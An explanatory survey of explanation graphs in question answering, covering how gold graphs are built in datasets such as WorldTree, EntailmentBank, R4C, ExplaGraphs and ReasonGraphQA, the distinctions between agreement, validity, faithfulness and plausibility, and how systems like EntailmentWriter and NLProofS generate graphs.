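# Explanation graphs as evidence of how question-answering systems reason

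## What an explanation graph is and what it is meant to show

An explanation graph is a diagram of the argument behind an answer. Its nodes are pieces of evidence or conclusions, its edges show which nodes support which others, and its paths end in the answer. The edges have a direction and never form a loop, so no statement can support itself, even indirectly. Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, build these graphs mainly for question answering. In this task, a system receives a question and a body of text, finds the relevant passages, and returns an answer. The graph accompanies the answer so that a reader can inspect how the answer should follow from the text.

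Many questions don't need an explanation graph. An encyclopedia gives the singer Thom Yorke's birth date in one sentence, and pointing to that sentence is explanation enough. Graphs become useful for multi-hop questions, which are meant to require combining two or more pieces of evidence. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which presents a dataset of about 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia, gives the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" A reader has to work out that this person is Thom Yorke before looking for a date. Other questions in the dataset ask for a comparison, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country.

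A small change of wording can remove the need to combine evidence. As Yang and colleagues point out, "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" looks like a comparison, yet someone who has only the Iron Maiden article can answer it. A shortcut is a way of reaching the right answer without combining the evidence as the question's writer intended. Because shortcuts exist, a correct answer is weak evidence that a system has reasoned, which is partly why researchers also ask systems to show their evidence.

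### From marked sentences to graphs

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of textual explanations and sorted the explanations into three types: highlights, which are parts of the input that justify the answer; free text; and structured explanations, which follow a prescribed form. HotpotQA provides highlights, because the crowd workers who wrote its questions also marked the sentences they had relied on. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone musician who died shortly before the album "Apple" was released. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the marked evidence is five sentences from two articles. The marks do not show how the sentences fit together, so the reader has to reconstruct the argument. *HyCE-RAG* (2026), which describes a retrieval system, similarly notes that when a system merely strings together loosely related passages,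 it is hard to explain where the final answer came from.

A chain of facts supplies the missing order. In *Learning to Explain* (Jhamtani and Clark, 2020), the question "What can cause a forest fire?" has the answer "static electricity", and the chain runs from static electricity to sparks and from sparks to the fire. Jhamtani and Clark were interested in questions whose wording does not reveal the steps. For example, whether a suit of armor conducts electricity depends on what armor is made of, but nothing in the question refers to materials. Their chains contain only two sentences each, however, and a single chain cannot show two separate lines of evidence that lead to the same conclusion.

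Explanation graphs are older than some of the simpler forms of explanation, so this section orders the forms by structure more than by date. In *WorldTree*, Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) wrote what they called explanation graphs for 1,680 elementary science questions, with an average of 6.3 sentences per explanation, and linked sentences that shared words. Shared words connect sentences only loosely, and Jansen and colleagues warn of systems that link a sentence about Apple computers to an inference about whether apples are fruit.

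*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) connects statements by inference instead of word overlap. Its dataset, EntailmentBank, contains 1,840 entailment trees, which are explanation graphs in tree form where every conclusion should follow from the statements directly below it. In one step, the conclusion that sodium chloride is a compound follows from the definition of a compound and the fact that sodium chloride consists of two chemically combined elements. That conclusion can then serve as a premise higher in the tree. The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps.

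### An example: two cities

A question adapted from the dataset ReasonGraphQA, which Zhu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Graph-hop Retrieval and Reasoning in Complex Question Answering over Textual Database*, introduced, will serve as the running example. Which city has more people, the capital of China or the largest city in the United States? The evidence is four sentences:

- E1: Beijing is the capital of China.
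- E2: Beijing has 21.886 million inhabitants.
- E3: New York is the largest city in the United States.
- E4: New York has 8.51 million inhabitants.

With Q for the question and A for the answer, the graph has two chains:

- Q → E1 → E2 → A
- Q → E3 → E4 → A

The answer is Beijing, although Zhu and colleagues print "Quebec" in their table, evidently by mistake. The gold graph is the reference graph that the dataset supplies for scoring a system's own graph. Some gold graphs come from human annotators, but Zhu and colleagues generated theirs with a program.

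The arrow from E1 to E2 links the fact that Beijing is the capital to the city's population figure. The first fact makes the figure relevant, because it identifies the city that the question is about, but it is not evidence that the figure is correct. An entailment tree for the same question would combine E1 and E2 into a new statement, that the capital of China has 21.886 million inhabitants. It would combine E3 and E4 in the same way, then derive the answer from the two new statements. The ReasonGraphQA graph leaves the reader to fill in those statements and compare the two numbers. Both are explanation graphs, but a reader can check more of the argument in the tree.

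An explanation graph, unlike a knowledge graph, belongs to one question and one answer, and its nodes are typically whole statements. A knowledge graph is a store of facts. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a graph of data whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them. In the running example, a knowledge graph would connect Beijing to China by the relation "capital of" and to a number by the relation "population", whether or not anyone ever asked about either. It may also contain loops, such as the paper's example of transport routes that lead from one Chilean city to others and back again. The statements in an explanation graph can still come from a knowledge graph, as the sentences in ReasonGraphQA did.

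Chain of thought resembles an explanation graph more closely. The term refers to intermediate steps that a language model writes in prose on the way to its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained such steps by putting a few worked examples, usually eight, into the prompt. For the two cities, a model might write that the capital of China is Beijing, that about 22 million people live there, that New York has about 8.5 million, and that Beijing is therefore larger. This has nearly the same content as the graph, but prose does not explicitly record which sentence supports which, so a program would have to extract those links before comparing the reasoning with a reference.

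### What the designers promise

Zhu and colleagues expect evidence graphs to provide readable intermediate results and better control over a model, "enabling users to easily identify errors by inspecting the outputs of intermediate steps". Suppose a system wrongly answers "New York". If its graph has the population of a single Beijing district where E2 should be, the error was in finding the evidence. If all four sentences are correct, the error was in the comparison. Dalvi and colleagues write that if systems could show a line of reasoning from known facts to the answer, "new opportunities for understanding and debugging the system's reasoning become possible", and users might even teach a machine interactively by correcting its mistakes.

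Researchers still have these hopes for newer systems. In *DocTrace*, Xiang, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a model that answers questions about long documents with tables and charts, and builds an evidence graph before giving the answer. They have financial auditing and medical analysis in mind, where users need to see how each conclusion was reached, and they call the resulting predictions "transparent and verifiable".

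Explanation graphs are expected both to justify answers and to help engineers debug the systems that produce them. WorldTree aimed to give users a justification for why an answer is correct, so that they could trust it or catch a serious error. The source of the justification doesn't matter for this purpose as long as it holds, just as a student can check a proof without knowing how the textbook's author found it. For debugging, the graph must also show the steps the system used, because repairing a faulty step will improve nothing if the system never used it. Wei and colleagues stopped short of claiming this for chain of thought. They called it "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", suggesting how the model might have reached its answer, and added that a full account of the underlying computation remained an open question.

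### Agreement, validity, faithfulness and plausibility

It takes four separate terms to keep these promises apart.

Agreement is how closely a system's graph matches the gold graph. It is the easiest property to measure, because a program can compare the nodes and edges directly, whatever they mean.

An explanation is valid if its evidence is true and each step follows from its premises. (Logicians call this soundness and use "validity" for the second condition alone.) In practice, people judge whether a step follows. Dalvi and colleagues asked their annotators for conclusions that a person would typically infer, and Jhamtani and Clark count a chain as valid if a person would reasonably conclude the answer from it. When Jhamtani and Clark had crowd workers judge chains, pairs of workers agreed on "valid" or "invalid" 74% of the time. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring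 AI Reasoning*, prefer mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, wherever a field allows them.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the remaining two terms. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". The paper gives the example of a system with a separate text generator that learned to imitate explanations written by people. The generator produces text that people find convincing, but nothing in its design ties that text to how the system reached its answer. Explanations like these, produced after the answer is fixed, are called post hoc.

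Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an evaluation of faithfulness should involve neither human judgments of quality nor gold labels provided by people. A gold label records what the model should have done, while an explanation has to account for wrong answers as well as right ones. If a system answers "New York" because it misread a figure, the gold graph for the two cities cannot be a faithful account of that answer. A system that reproduces the gold graph for hundreds of questions has located the right evidence, but it may not have used that evidence to answer. A model trained on gold graphs can become good at writing them while producing its answers some other way.

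The field uses terms loosely enough to hide the difference. DocTrace's training includes a "graph faithfulness reward", by which Xiang and colleagues mean faithfulness to the evidence in the document. The reward scores how much the model's evidence overlaps with that of a reference graph, how similar their connections are, how complete the model's graph is, and whether it is well formed. One language model produced the reference graphs, and a second checked them. In the terms above, the reward mostly measures agreement, and no part of it depends on how the model arrived at its answer.

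Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a strictly faithful explanation as a "unicorn", because any explanation simplifies the process it describes. They ask instead how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input. For a graph with four sentences, the practical question is whether the answer depends on those sentences in the way the edges indicate. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing this by intervention, which means deliberately changing something to see whether the answer changes too. If E2 were changed to give Beijing a population of 2 million, a system that really used the graph should switch its answer to New York.

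Agreement, validity and faithfulness can each occur without the other two. For example, a system could answer the question about the two cities by comparing the populations of their countries. China has about 1.4 billion people and the United States about 340 million, so this shortcut would lead the system to pick the Chinese city, which is the right answer. Three different graphs might accompany that answer.

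In one case, E4 contains a misprint from the dataset that puts New York's population at 18.51 million. The misprint is part of the gold graph, and the system has learned to imitate such graphs, so it reproduces the error and its graph matches the gold graph perfectly. The graph is still invalid, because one of its sentences is false, and unfaithful, because the system did not use any city's population to reach its answer. Such errors are uncommon. In a sample of 500 evidence sentences, Zhu and colleagues found 7 that did not match the database facts behind them.

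The system could instead produce Q → E1 → E5 → A, where E5 is the true statement that Beijing has more inhabitants than any city in the United States. This argument is valid and shorter than the gold one. The graph contains only one of the four gold sentences, so agreement is low, and it is as unfaithful as before. Zhu and colleagues concede that some of their complex questions have several possible graphs. Dalvi and colleagues treat the gold tree, apart from reorderings, as the only valid one, and call this an approximation that makes automatic scoring feasible.

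Finally, the graph might show what the system actually did, with the populations of the two countries as evidence and an edge from each to the answer. This graph is faithful, but it has no sentence in common with the gold graph. It is also invalid, even though its evidence is true, because a larger country does not necessarily have larger cities.

Most readers would find the argument through E5 convincing and the one about countries silly, but only the one about countries would lead an engineer to the fault. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence and hide how a model fails. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is both plausible and unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes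 the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

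## How people and programs make the gold graphs

Scoring a system's graph requires a gold graph to compare it with. Trained annotators, paid crowd workers and computer programs have all made gold graphs. The resulting datasets differ in what a node contains, what an edge means and how the graphs were checked.

### Trained annotators: WorldTree and EntailmentBank

In WorldTree, a node is a table row that reads as a sentence, such as "water is a kind of liquid". Jansen and colleagues built 62 tables, most of them covering one kind of relation each, such as what things are made of or what causes what. Keeping the facts in tables let annotators reuse the same sentence in many explanations. The most common one, "an animal is a kind of organism", appears in 89 explanations.

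An edge in WorldTree means only that two sentences share a word, or that a sentence shares a word with the question or the answer. Annotators chose the sentences, and the edges followed from the wording. This rule forced them to include some sentences only to supply a missing word. One question is what happens as the kinetic energy of water molecules increases, and the answer is that liquid water becomes water vapor. The explanation needs the facts that temperature rises with kinetic energy and that boiling means turning from a liquid into a gas by adding heat energy. It also contains "to add means to increase" and "temperature is a measure of heat energy", which connect the wording of those two facts.

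Jansen and colleagues label such sentences "lexical glue." They also label background sentences, which elaborate on the topic but aren't strictly needed for the inference. A WorldTree graph can therefore contain nodes that its annotators considered unnecessary.

Each annotator trained for about 60 hours. Writing an explanation then took 5 to 10 minutes, and reviewing it took about 5 more. The annotator who wrote it went over it twice, a second annotator suggested changes, and the first made them. The annotators wrote for a reader aged five or younger, so they included much that an adult would take for granted. Jansen and colleagues started with 2,201 questions and left out about a fifth, mostly because those questions needed spatial or mathematical knowledge that didn't fit into the tables.

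They don't report how often two annotators agreed, reasoning that a question can have many correct explanations and a fact can have many wordings. Instead, their software showed annotators earlier explanations of similar questions to keep the new ones consistent. This makes the graphs resemble each other, but it doesn't show how similar two annotators' graphs would have been if they had worked separately.

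EntailmentBank takes most of its facts from WorldTree, but its annotators also wrote the conclusions drawn from them. An edge runs from each premise to the conclusion it helps support. Dalvi and colleagues trained three graduate and undergraduate students to build the trees. For each question, the software offered a ranked pool of facts. The student picked the useful ones, added any that were missing, and worked upward until a conclusion answered the question. A different author then reviewed every step. Each tree took about 20 minutes, and the full dataset took about 600 paid hours. The trees average 3.2 steps, but half have only one or two, and the rest have between 3 and 17.

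One question concerns a student who leaves a bar of chocolate in the sun on a hot day. Which property changes as the chocolate melts? The answer is its shape, and the gold tree gets there from six facts in five steps:

1. Chocolate is usually a solid, and it is a kind of substance. Therefore, chocolate is a solid substance.
2. Matter in the solid phase has a definite shape. Together with step 1, this gives the conclusion that solid chocolate has a definite shape.
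3. Melting means changing from a solid to a liquid by increasing heat energy, and chocolate melts in sunlight. Therefore, chocolate changes from a solid to a liquid when it melts.
4. Matter in the liquid phase has a variable shape. Together with step 3, this gives the conclusion that melted chocolate has a variable shape.
5. Solid chocolate has a definite shape and melted chocolate a variable one, so the shape of chocolate changes when it melts.

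Most people would accept all of this. A logician might object that step 1 drops the word "usually", and that step 3 doesn't need the fact about sunlight because the definition of melting is enough. The guidelines allow this looseness because their standard is what a person would typically infer.

### Crowd workers: R4C and ExplaGraphs

In *R4C*, Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) set out to collect explanations on a larger scale without experts. They began with HotpotQA, whose marked sentences often contain more than the argument needs. For the question about the Mother Love Bone musician, one marked sentence states that "Return to Olympus" is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band, but only the second fact matters to the answer.

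R4C breaks the evidence into triples, each made of two entities and the relation between them, such as "Andrew Wood", "is a member of" and "Mother Love Bone". Each triple is one step of the explanation. Workers did not draw edges between the triples. To count the edges in R4C and in a later version of WorldTree, Dalvi and colleagues had to infer them from overlapping words.

Of the 256 workers who took a qualification test, 45 passed. For each question, three workers first answered it from the articles, then clicked on sentences and wrote triples in their own words. Inoue and colleagues threw out submissions with a wrong answer and kept only questions that still had three explanations. In the part of the data reserved for evaluation, they also kept a question only if other crowd workers judged that the triples were enough to answer it. This left 4,588 questions and 13,764 sets of triples.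 About two-thirds of the sets have only two triples.

Three sets per question capture some of the variety in how people phrase things. For example, workers expressed location as "is in", "is a town in" and "is located in". To check accuracy, two outside experts compared 50 triples with the sentences they were based on, and both judged that 48 of the triples followed from their sentences. The experts judged each triple separately, whereas the crowd workers had judged whether the triples together lead to the answer.

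*ExplaGraphs* (Saha, Yadav and colleagues, 2021) covers a related task, stance prediction, in which a system receives a belief and an argument and must decide whether the argument supports or counters the belief. Each node is a concept of at most three words, such as "food", and each edge is labeled with a commonsense relation from a fixed list, such as "causes" or "desires". A statement consists of an edge and the two concepts it joins, so a node alone can't be true or false. For the belief that factory farming should be banned, one graph contains the statements that factory farming causes food and that millions desire food. It also links "necessary" to "banned" by "not desires", a clumsy way of saying that people don't want to ban something necessary.

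Each graph must have three to eight edges, hang together in one piece, contain no loops, and use at least two concepts from the belief and two from the argument. Software in the worker's browser checked these rules automatically. Meaning was harder to check, and Saha and colleagues did it in a cycle:

- A worker who knows the belief, the argument and the correct stance draws a graph.
- Three other workers see only the belief and the graph. Each decides whether the graph supports the belief, counters it or is incorrect.
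- The graph passes if the majority choice matches the correct stance. If it fails, another worker repairs it by adding, removing or replacing statements, and it goes back to be checked.

By this standard, 67% of the graphs were correct after the first check, 81% after one round of repair, and 90% after a second. The dataset contains 3,166 belief-argument pairs, with two graphs for each of the 400 pairs in the test set.

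Hiding the argument and the stance from the checkers is a good safeguard, because they can't approve a graph just for reaching the stance they expect. A weak graph can still pass. A checker who reads that something "necessary" does "not desire" to be "banned" can guess the stance from that edge alone, although the instructions ask checkers to reject graphs with incoherent statements. The cycle also rechecks only the graphs that failed. A bad graph that passes by luck stays in, so the rise to 90% partly reflects repeated chances to pass.

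### A program: ReasonGraphQA

Zhu and colleagues avoided using annotators by taking questions from KQA Pro, an earlier dataset that pairs each question with a small program that finds its answer in a knowledge graph. For the question about the two cities, the program would look up the capital of China and its population, look up the largest city in the United States and its population, and select the city with the larger population.

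Zhu and colleagues first match each operation in the program to the facts it uses in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. A language model then turns each fact into a sentence, sometimes adding one or two other facts about the same entity to make the text more natural, which is why the original sentence about Beijing also mentions a history of more than 3,000 years. Software rejects sentences that leave out an entity and uses a similarity score to select the best of several candidates. To make retrieval harder, the team mixes the gold sentences with others. A third of these resemble the question in meaning, a third state different facts about the same entities, and a third are random.

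The edges follow the order in which the program uses the facts, so E1 comes before E2 in the two-city graph. Comparing the two populations requires no additional fact, so it gets no node, and the two chains meet at the answer.

Zhu and colleagues keep a question only if its graph meets five conditions. Each sentence must contain at least one fact, each question must have a clear graph, the graph must have no loops, its nodes must connect back to the root, and no sentence may occur twice on a path. This leaves 14,678 questions, whose graphs have 262 distinct shapes. Two graphs have the same shape if they differ only in the sentences at their nodes. About a fifth of the graphs contain just one chain with one sentence. A third are like the two-city graph, with several chains and more than one step.

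Three graduate students assessed samples of the data. They judged 92 of 100 text collections, each with 25 sentences, to be of good quality overall, and found few errors in the individual sentences they checked. Even when the sentences are accurate, though, the edges between them may not make sense. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the question is whether the film *Veronica Mars* or the sequel to *Rambo III* is shorter. The graph has an edge from the sentence about the sequel's release to the one giving the length of *Veronica Mars*, although the two facts are unrelated. The sentence about the length of the sequel, *Rambo*, also wrongly calls it a television series. One example can't show how common such edges are, but the five rules would not catch them, because the rules concern the form of the graph and not whether its edges make sense.

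### Are gold explanations valid arguments?

The checks described so far rely on people's sense of what follows from what. In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas (2021) applied a stricter standard to three datasets: WorldTree; QASC, whose explanations each contain two facts; and e-SNLI, in which crowd workers explain why one sentence implies another. They did not audit R4C, EntailmentBank, ExplaGraphs or ReasonGraphQA.

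Valentino and colleagues treated each explanation as a set of premises, and combined the question with its correct answer to form the conclusion. They translated both into first-order logic, a formal language with exact meanings for words such as "all", "some" and "not", and checked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. This tests only half of validity as defined earlier, because it does not check whether the premises are true.

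Their worked example comes from WorldTree. Students are studying bean plants, and the question asks which trait is not affected by changes in the environment. The answer is seed type. According to the explanation, seed type is an inherited characteristic, inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. It also includes the facts that a bean plant is a plant, a plant is an organism, and "trait" means "characteristic".

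The conclusion doesn't follow, although the explanation sounds complete. If the environment affects acquired characteristics, it might affect inherited ones as well. The argument requires that the environment affect *only* acquired characteristics, and Valentino and colleagues allow that reading of the sentence. Even then, nothing connects being affected by the environment to being affected by a *change* in the environment. A further premise would connect them, so the researchers classified the explanation as missing a plausible premise.

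They sorted every explanation into one of five classes:

| Class | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, every premise needed | 12.24% | 17.65% | 31.37% |
| Valid, some premises redundant | 26.53% | 7.84% | 31.37% |
| Missing a plausible premise | 38.78% | 21.57% | 17.65% |
| Logical error | 6.12% | 17.65% | 9.80% |
| No discernible argument | 16.33% | 35.29% | 9.80% |

Only 39% of the WorldTree explanations and 25% of the QASC explanations were logically valid, compared with 63% for e-SNLI, whose inferences are generally simpler. A system could therefore match a gold explanation perfectly and still give an argument that is not strictly valid.

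How serious this is depends on whether a missing premise counts as a fault. People leave out what they expect the listener to know, and few readers would object to the bean plant explanation. If a missing premise is acceptable, the share of faulty explanations falls to 22% for WorldTree but is still 53% for QASC. Some of the QASC explanations are plainly wrong. One concludes that chordates belong to the vertebrates because both have a closed circulatory system. Sharing a feature does not make one group part of another, and vertebrates are in fact a kind of chordate.

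Valentino and colleagues also checked whether the explanations rule out the other answer options. In 27% of the WorldTree sample and 49% of the QASC sample, more than one option was plausible and the explanation gave no reason to prefer the gold answer.

These percentages are rough. The paper describes samples of 100 explanations per dataset, but its figures exactly match samples of 49, 51 and 51. With 49 explanations, the 39% for WorldTree could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. The same sentence can also be translated into logic in different ways. Two researchers in the field independently classified 20 examples from each dataset and chose the same class about 72% of the time.

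Ordinary readers don't agree much better when they use a looser standard. Jhamtani and Clark had three crowd workers judge each of about 98,000 candidate chains for QASC questions, asking only whether the two facts reasonably justified the answer. The workers' agreement was 0.37 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Jhamtani and Clark trained a model to recognize valid chains, they counted all of QASC's own gold chains as valid, although three-quarters of those checked in the logical audit were not. The different standards explain part of this gap, but the chordate example would be hard to defend under either.

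### Language models as annotators

By 2026, some researchers were using language models for part of the annotation. In *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering*, Jin, Yan and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a system to select the important nodes in an ExplaGraphs graph. The dataset records the correct stance but doesn't mark which nodes matter most, so they gave Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model from 2023, the whole graph, both statements and the correct stance, and asked it to pick the nodes on the critical path of reasoning. They call its choices "pseudo-gold" and used them only in training.

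For the statements "Women should be allowed in military combat" and "Females as soldiers should be acceptable", Llama picked the nodes "strength", "military combat" and "females". Jin and colleagues inspected such choices by hand and found them reasonable. They then gave the same instructions to a second model, GPT-4o-mini. The two models picked at least one node in common in 80.44% of the graphs, and GPT-4o-mini picked 83.75% of the nodes that Llama picked.

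This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the average graph has only about five nodes. Two annotators who each picked two nodes out of five at random would have at least one in common 70% of the time, and if each picked three, they always would. The 83.75% doesn't count extra nodes against a model, so a model that picked every node would score 100%. The two figures also can't both be averages over all the graphs. Where the models have no node in common, GPT-4o-mini has found none of Llama's nodes, so the average share it finds can't be higher than 80.44%. Jin and colleagues may have pooled the nodes from all graphs or left some graphs out. We can't tell how far the models' agreement exceeds chance without knowing how many nodes each one picked.

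DocTrace, also from 2026, goes further by using language models to both write and check its reference graphs. Two papers don't establish a general practice, but they show that a "gold" or "reference" label no longer implies that a person decided what belongs in the graph.

### Whose reasoning a gold graph records

The people and models that made these graphs were mostly justifying an answer they already had. WorldTree and EntailmentBank annotators worked from the question and its correct answer. The workers who drew graphs for ExplaGraphs had the correct stance, and so did Llama when it marked the nodes. R4C's workers had to find the answer themselves, but their explanations were kept only if their answer was correct.

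A gold graph isn't even a reliable record of how its annotator thinks. The student who built the chocolate tree presumably knew at once that melting chocolate loses its shape, but the tree has five steps because the guidelines asked for small inferences and for all the knowledge a young child would need. The same student would have picked sentences that share words under WorldTree's rules, and written a few triples under R4C's.

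ReasonGraphQA differs in that its program can compute the answer from the facts in the graph. The graph is therefore a fairly direct record of how the dataset's program computes the answer, not of how a question-answering system does.

The makers of all five datasets did not observe the systems later scored against their graphs, so a match with a gold graph is not direct evidence of how a system reached its answer.

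## How systems produce a graph, and when the answer enters

A graph can help produce an answer only if it exists before the answer, and many explanation-graph systems don't work in that order. Some receive the correct answer as input and build a graph to support it. Others build a graph and pass its evidence to a separate model, called a reader, which then answers the question. A language model can also write the graph and the answer together. The graphs may look alike in all three cases, so a graph's appearance doesn't show whether or how it helped produce the answer.

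### Explaining a known answer

Dalvi and colleagues trained a model called EntailmentWriter on the trees in EntailmentBank. The model takes as input a question, the correct answer, a hypothesis that restates the two as one sentence, and a collection of facts. For the two cities, the hypothesis would be "The capital of China has more people than the largest city in the United States." EntailmentWriter then generates an entailment tree that ends in the hypothesis, but it doesn't answer the question itself.

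EntailmentWriter is based on T5, a language model that converts one text into another, so it has to write the tree as text. Each fact in the input has a label such as "sent1", and "hypot" stands for the hypothesis. When the tree needs a new conclusion, the model labels it "int1", "int2" and so on, and writes it out. The symbol "&" joins premises, and "->" means "entails". With E1 to E4 as sent1 to sent4, the tree for the two cities would be:

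```
sent1 & sent2 -> int1: The capital of China has 21.886 million inhabitants;
sent3 & sent4 -> int2: The largest city in the United States has 8.51 million inhabitants;
int1 & int2 -> hypot
```

The conclusion was part of the model's input, and "hypot" merely refers to it. The text still runs from the evidence to the conclusion, as if the model had worked out which city is larger from four facts. EntailmentBank also contains only correct answers, so the model had no examples of hypotheses that can't be proved. It might well also produce a tree for the false hypothesis that New York is larger.

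The answer can even determine which facts the model receives. In the hardest version of the task, the facts come from a whole corpus, which is too long for T5 to read, so a search program selects 25 sentences using a query that includes the answer. A system that still had to find the answer couldn't search this way. Even with the answer in the query, the program finds only 66.1% of the gold sentences on average.

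Sometimes the answer appears too early in the tree. In one example, the hypothesis is that compression waves move objects in the same direction as the wave. An intermediate step should have concluded that longitudinal waves are also called compression waves, but the model wrote the hypothesis there and then repeated it at the end. Dalvi and colleagues found this kind of error in less than 5% of the 50 imperfect trees they examined.

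In another tree, the question is whether a person can see someone in a dark room, and the answer is no. But the model generated an intermediate conclusion that the person outside can see the one inside. If a system had answered "yes", an engineer might think this step caused the error. Here the step can't have caused a wrong answer, because the correct answer was fixed in advance.

Dalvi and colleagues also trained a version that receives only the question and answer and writes all the facts itself. When asked to explain why cheese won't melt in the fridge, it wrote that a refrigerator is used for cooling, that the cheese will therefore stay cold, and that cold objects don't melt in cold temperatures. In a sample of its trees for questions from another dataset, about 35% were valid and informative. About a quarter of the rest were valid but mostly repeated the question and answer.

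A third version explains one level at a time, so a user can select a premise and ask for the reasons behind it. Like the others, it explains an answer it is given.

### Checking the steps

Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, give an example of how the answer can affect a step less visibly. The hypothesis is that the next new moon will occur on June 30. The premises of one step are that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase returns 28 days after it last occurred. EntailmentWriter generated the conclusion that the next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2. That gives June 30, but neither premise mentions June. Yang, Deng and Chen attribute the error to the hypothesis in the model's input.

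Several earlier systems withheld the hypothesis from the component that writes conclusions. This prevents such leaks, but the component then tends to produce many valid conclusions that don't help prove the hypothesis. For example, it could conclude from the facts about the two cities that Beijing and New York are both cities.

Yang, Deng and Chen's system, NLProofS, keeps the hypothesis in the input and adds a check on each step. A prover model proposes steps toward the hypothesis. A separate verifier model receives only the premises and conclusion of a single step and scores how likely the step is to be valid. Yang, Deng and Chen trained the verifier on steps from gold trees and on faulty steps generated by a program. In the new moon example, NLProofS produced the conclusion that the next new moon will occur 28 days after the last one, which does follow from the premises.

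The system then searches for the tree with the best overall score. Each fact in the input has a score of 1, and every conclusion has the lowest score found among its premises and the step that produced it:

score of a conclusion = min(score of the step, scores of its premises)

A tree's score is therefore the lowest score among its steps. In an invented example, the step from E1 and E2 scores 0.9, the step from E3 and E4 0.6, and the final comparison 0.8, so the tree scores 0.6. If the prover then finds a conclusion from E3 and E4 that scores 0.85, NLProofS replaces the old step and the tree's score rises to 0.8. The search stops when no new step improves the graph.

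The check isn't fully independent of the answer, because a step's score is the average of the verifier's score and the probability the prover assigned to the step. The prover's input includes the hypothesis, so its probability can raise the score of a doubtful step that leads to the answer.

Other systems from the same year also build the tree step by step toward a given hypothesis. METGEN (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) has separate modules for different kinds of inference, such as applying a general rule to a particular case. Some modules work forward from two premises to a conclusion, and others work backward from a conclusion and one premise to the missing premise. A controller chooses which step to take next. RLET uses reinforcement learning to train the choice of steps, with a reward based on the quality of the whole tree.

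NLProofS can also find an answer, although not on EntailmentBank. In RuleTaker, a dataset of simple artificial sentences, a hypothesis may be provable, disprovable or neither. NLProofS tries to prove both the hypothesis and its negation, and a simple classifier uses the two proof scores to choose among the three answers. Its accuracy was 99.3%.

Accuracy fell to 64.3% without the search and the verifier, and was 67.0% with the search but without the verifier's scores. Yang, Deng and Chen explain that a prover trained only on valid proofs learns to give high scores to proofs of true statements, but not necessarily low scores to proofs of false ones. EntailmentWriter's training has the same gap, so a fluent tree from it is weak evidence that the answer it received was correct.

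### Finding the evidence before answering

For ReasonGraphQA, Zhu and colleagues built a system that receives the question and a collection of sentences, but not the answer. Their method, Bidirectional Graph Retrieval, searches for the graph from both ends.

The forward search starts with the question. BERT, a language model, converts the question and the sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a small neural network uses these to select the next sentences. For the two cities, it should select E1, which identifies Beijing as the capital, and E3, which identifies New York as the largest city. The system adds each sentence to its path before searching again, so after E1 it looks for a sentence that fits both the question and the information about Beijing, and should find E2. The path through E3 should lead to E4 in the same way. The search ends when it finds no more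 sentences to add.

An early mistake in this search can cause later ones. If the system misses E1, it is less likely to look for the population of Beijing. The backward search therefore starts with the sentences nearest the answer, E2 and E4, and looks for the ones that should precede them. It has to identify these sentences without having the answer.

To decide how to combine the two graphs, the system measures how much they overlap:

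overlap = number of edges in both graphs ÷ number of edges in at least one graph

It compares the result with a threshold, which Zhu and colleagues set at 0.2. Their equation and their explanation of it give different rules for what happens next:

| | Overlap above the threshold | Overlap below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | Combine all edges from both graphs | Keep the backward graph |
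| Explanation in the text | Keep the backward graph | Keep only the edges that both graphs share |

This difference can change which edges the system recovers. The gold graph for the two cities has four edges, not counting those to the answer. If the forward search misses E3 → E4, the backward search misses Q → E1, and both find the other two, the overlap is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. A system that follows the equation then combines the graphs and recovers all four edges, while one that follows the explanation in the text keeps the backward graph and never recovers Q → E1. A later passage on the effect of the threshold matches the equation, so Zhu and colleagues probably used the equation.

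### What the reader receives

Once the graph is complete, a T5 reader answers the question. It receives the sentences in an order based on the graph, such as E1, E2, E3, E4, but not the edges, so nothing marks E2 and E3 as belonging to different chains. A graph with all four sentences in one chain would produce the same input. Zhu and colleagues trained the reader on questions paired with gold evidence, so it learned to answer from correctly selected sentences.

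The reader model answered 70.2% of the 1,469 test questions correctly with Bidirectional Graph Retrieval and 67.4% with DPR, an existing retrieval method that selects sentences without building a graph. The difference is about 41 questions.

This gain shouldn't be credited to the graph's structure, because the reader had more of the evidence it needed. Bidirectional Graph Retrieval found 95.2% of the gold sentences, while DPR found 88.0% even though Zhu and colleagues gave it the number of sentences to retrieve for each question. To isolate the effect of the structure, they would have to give the reader the same sentences in graph order and in random order.

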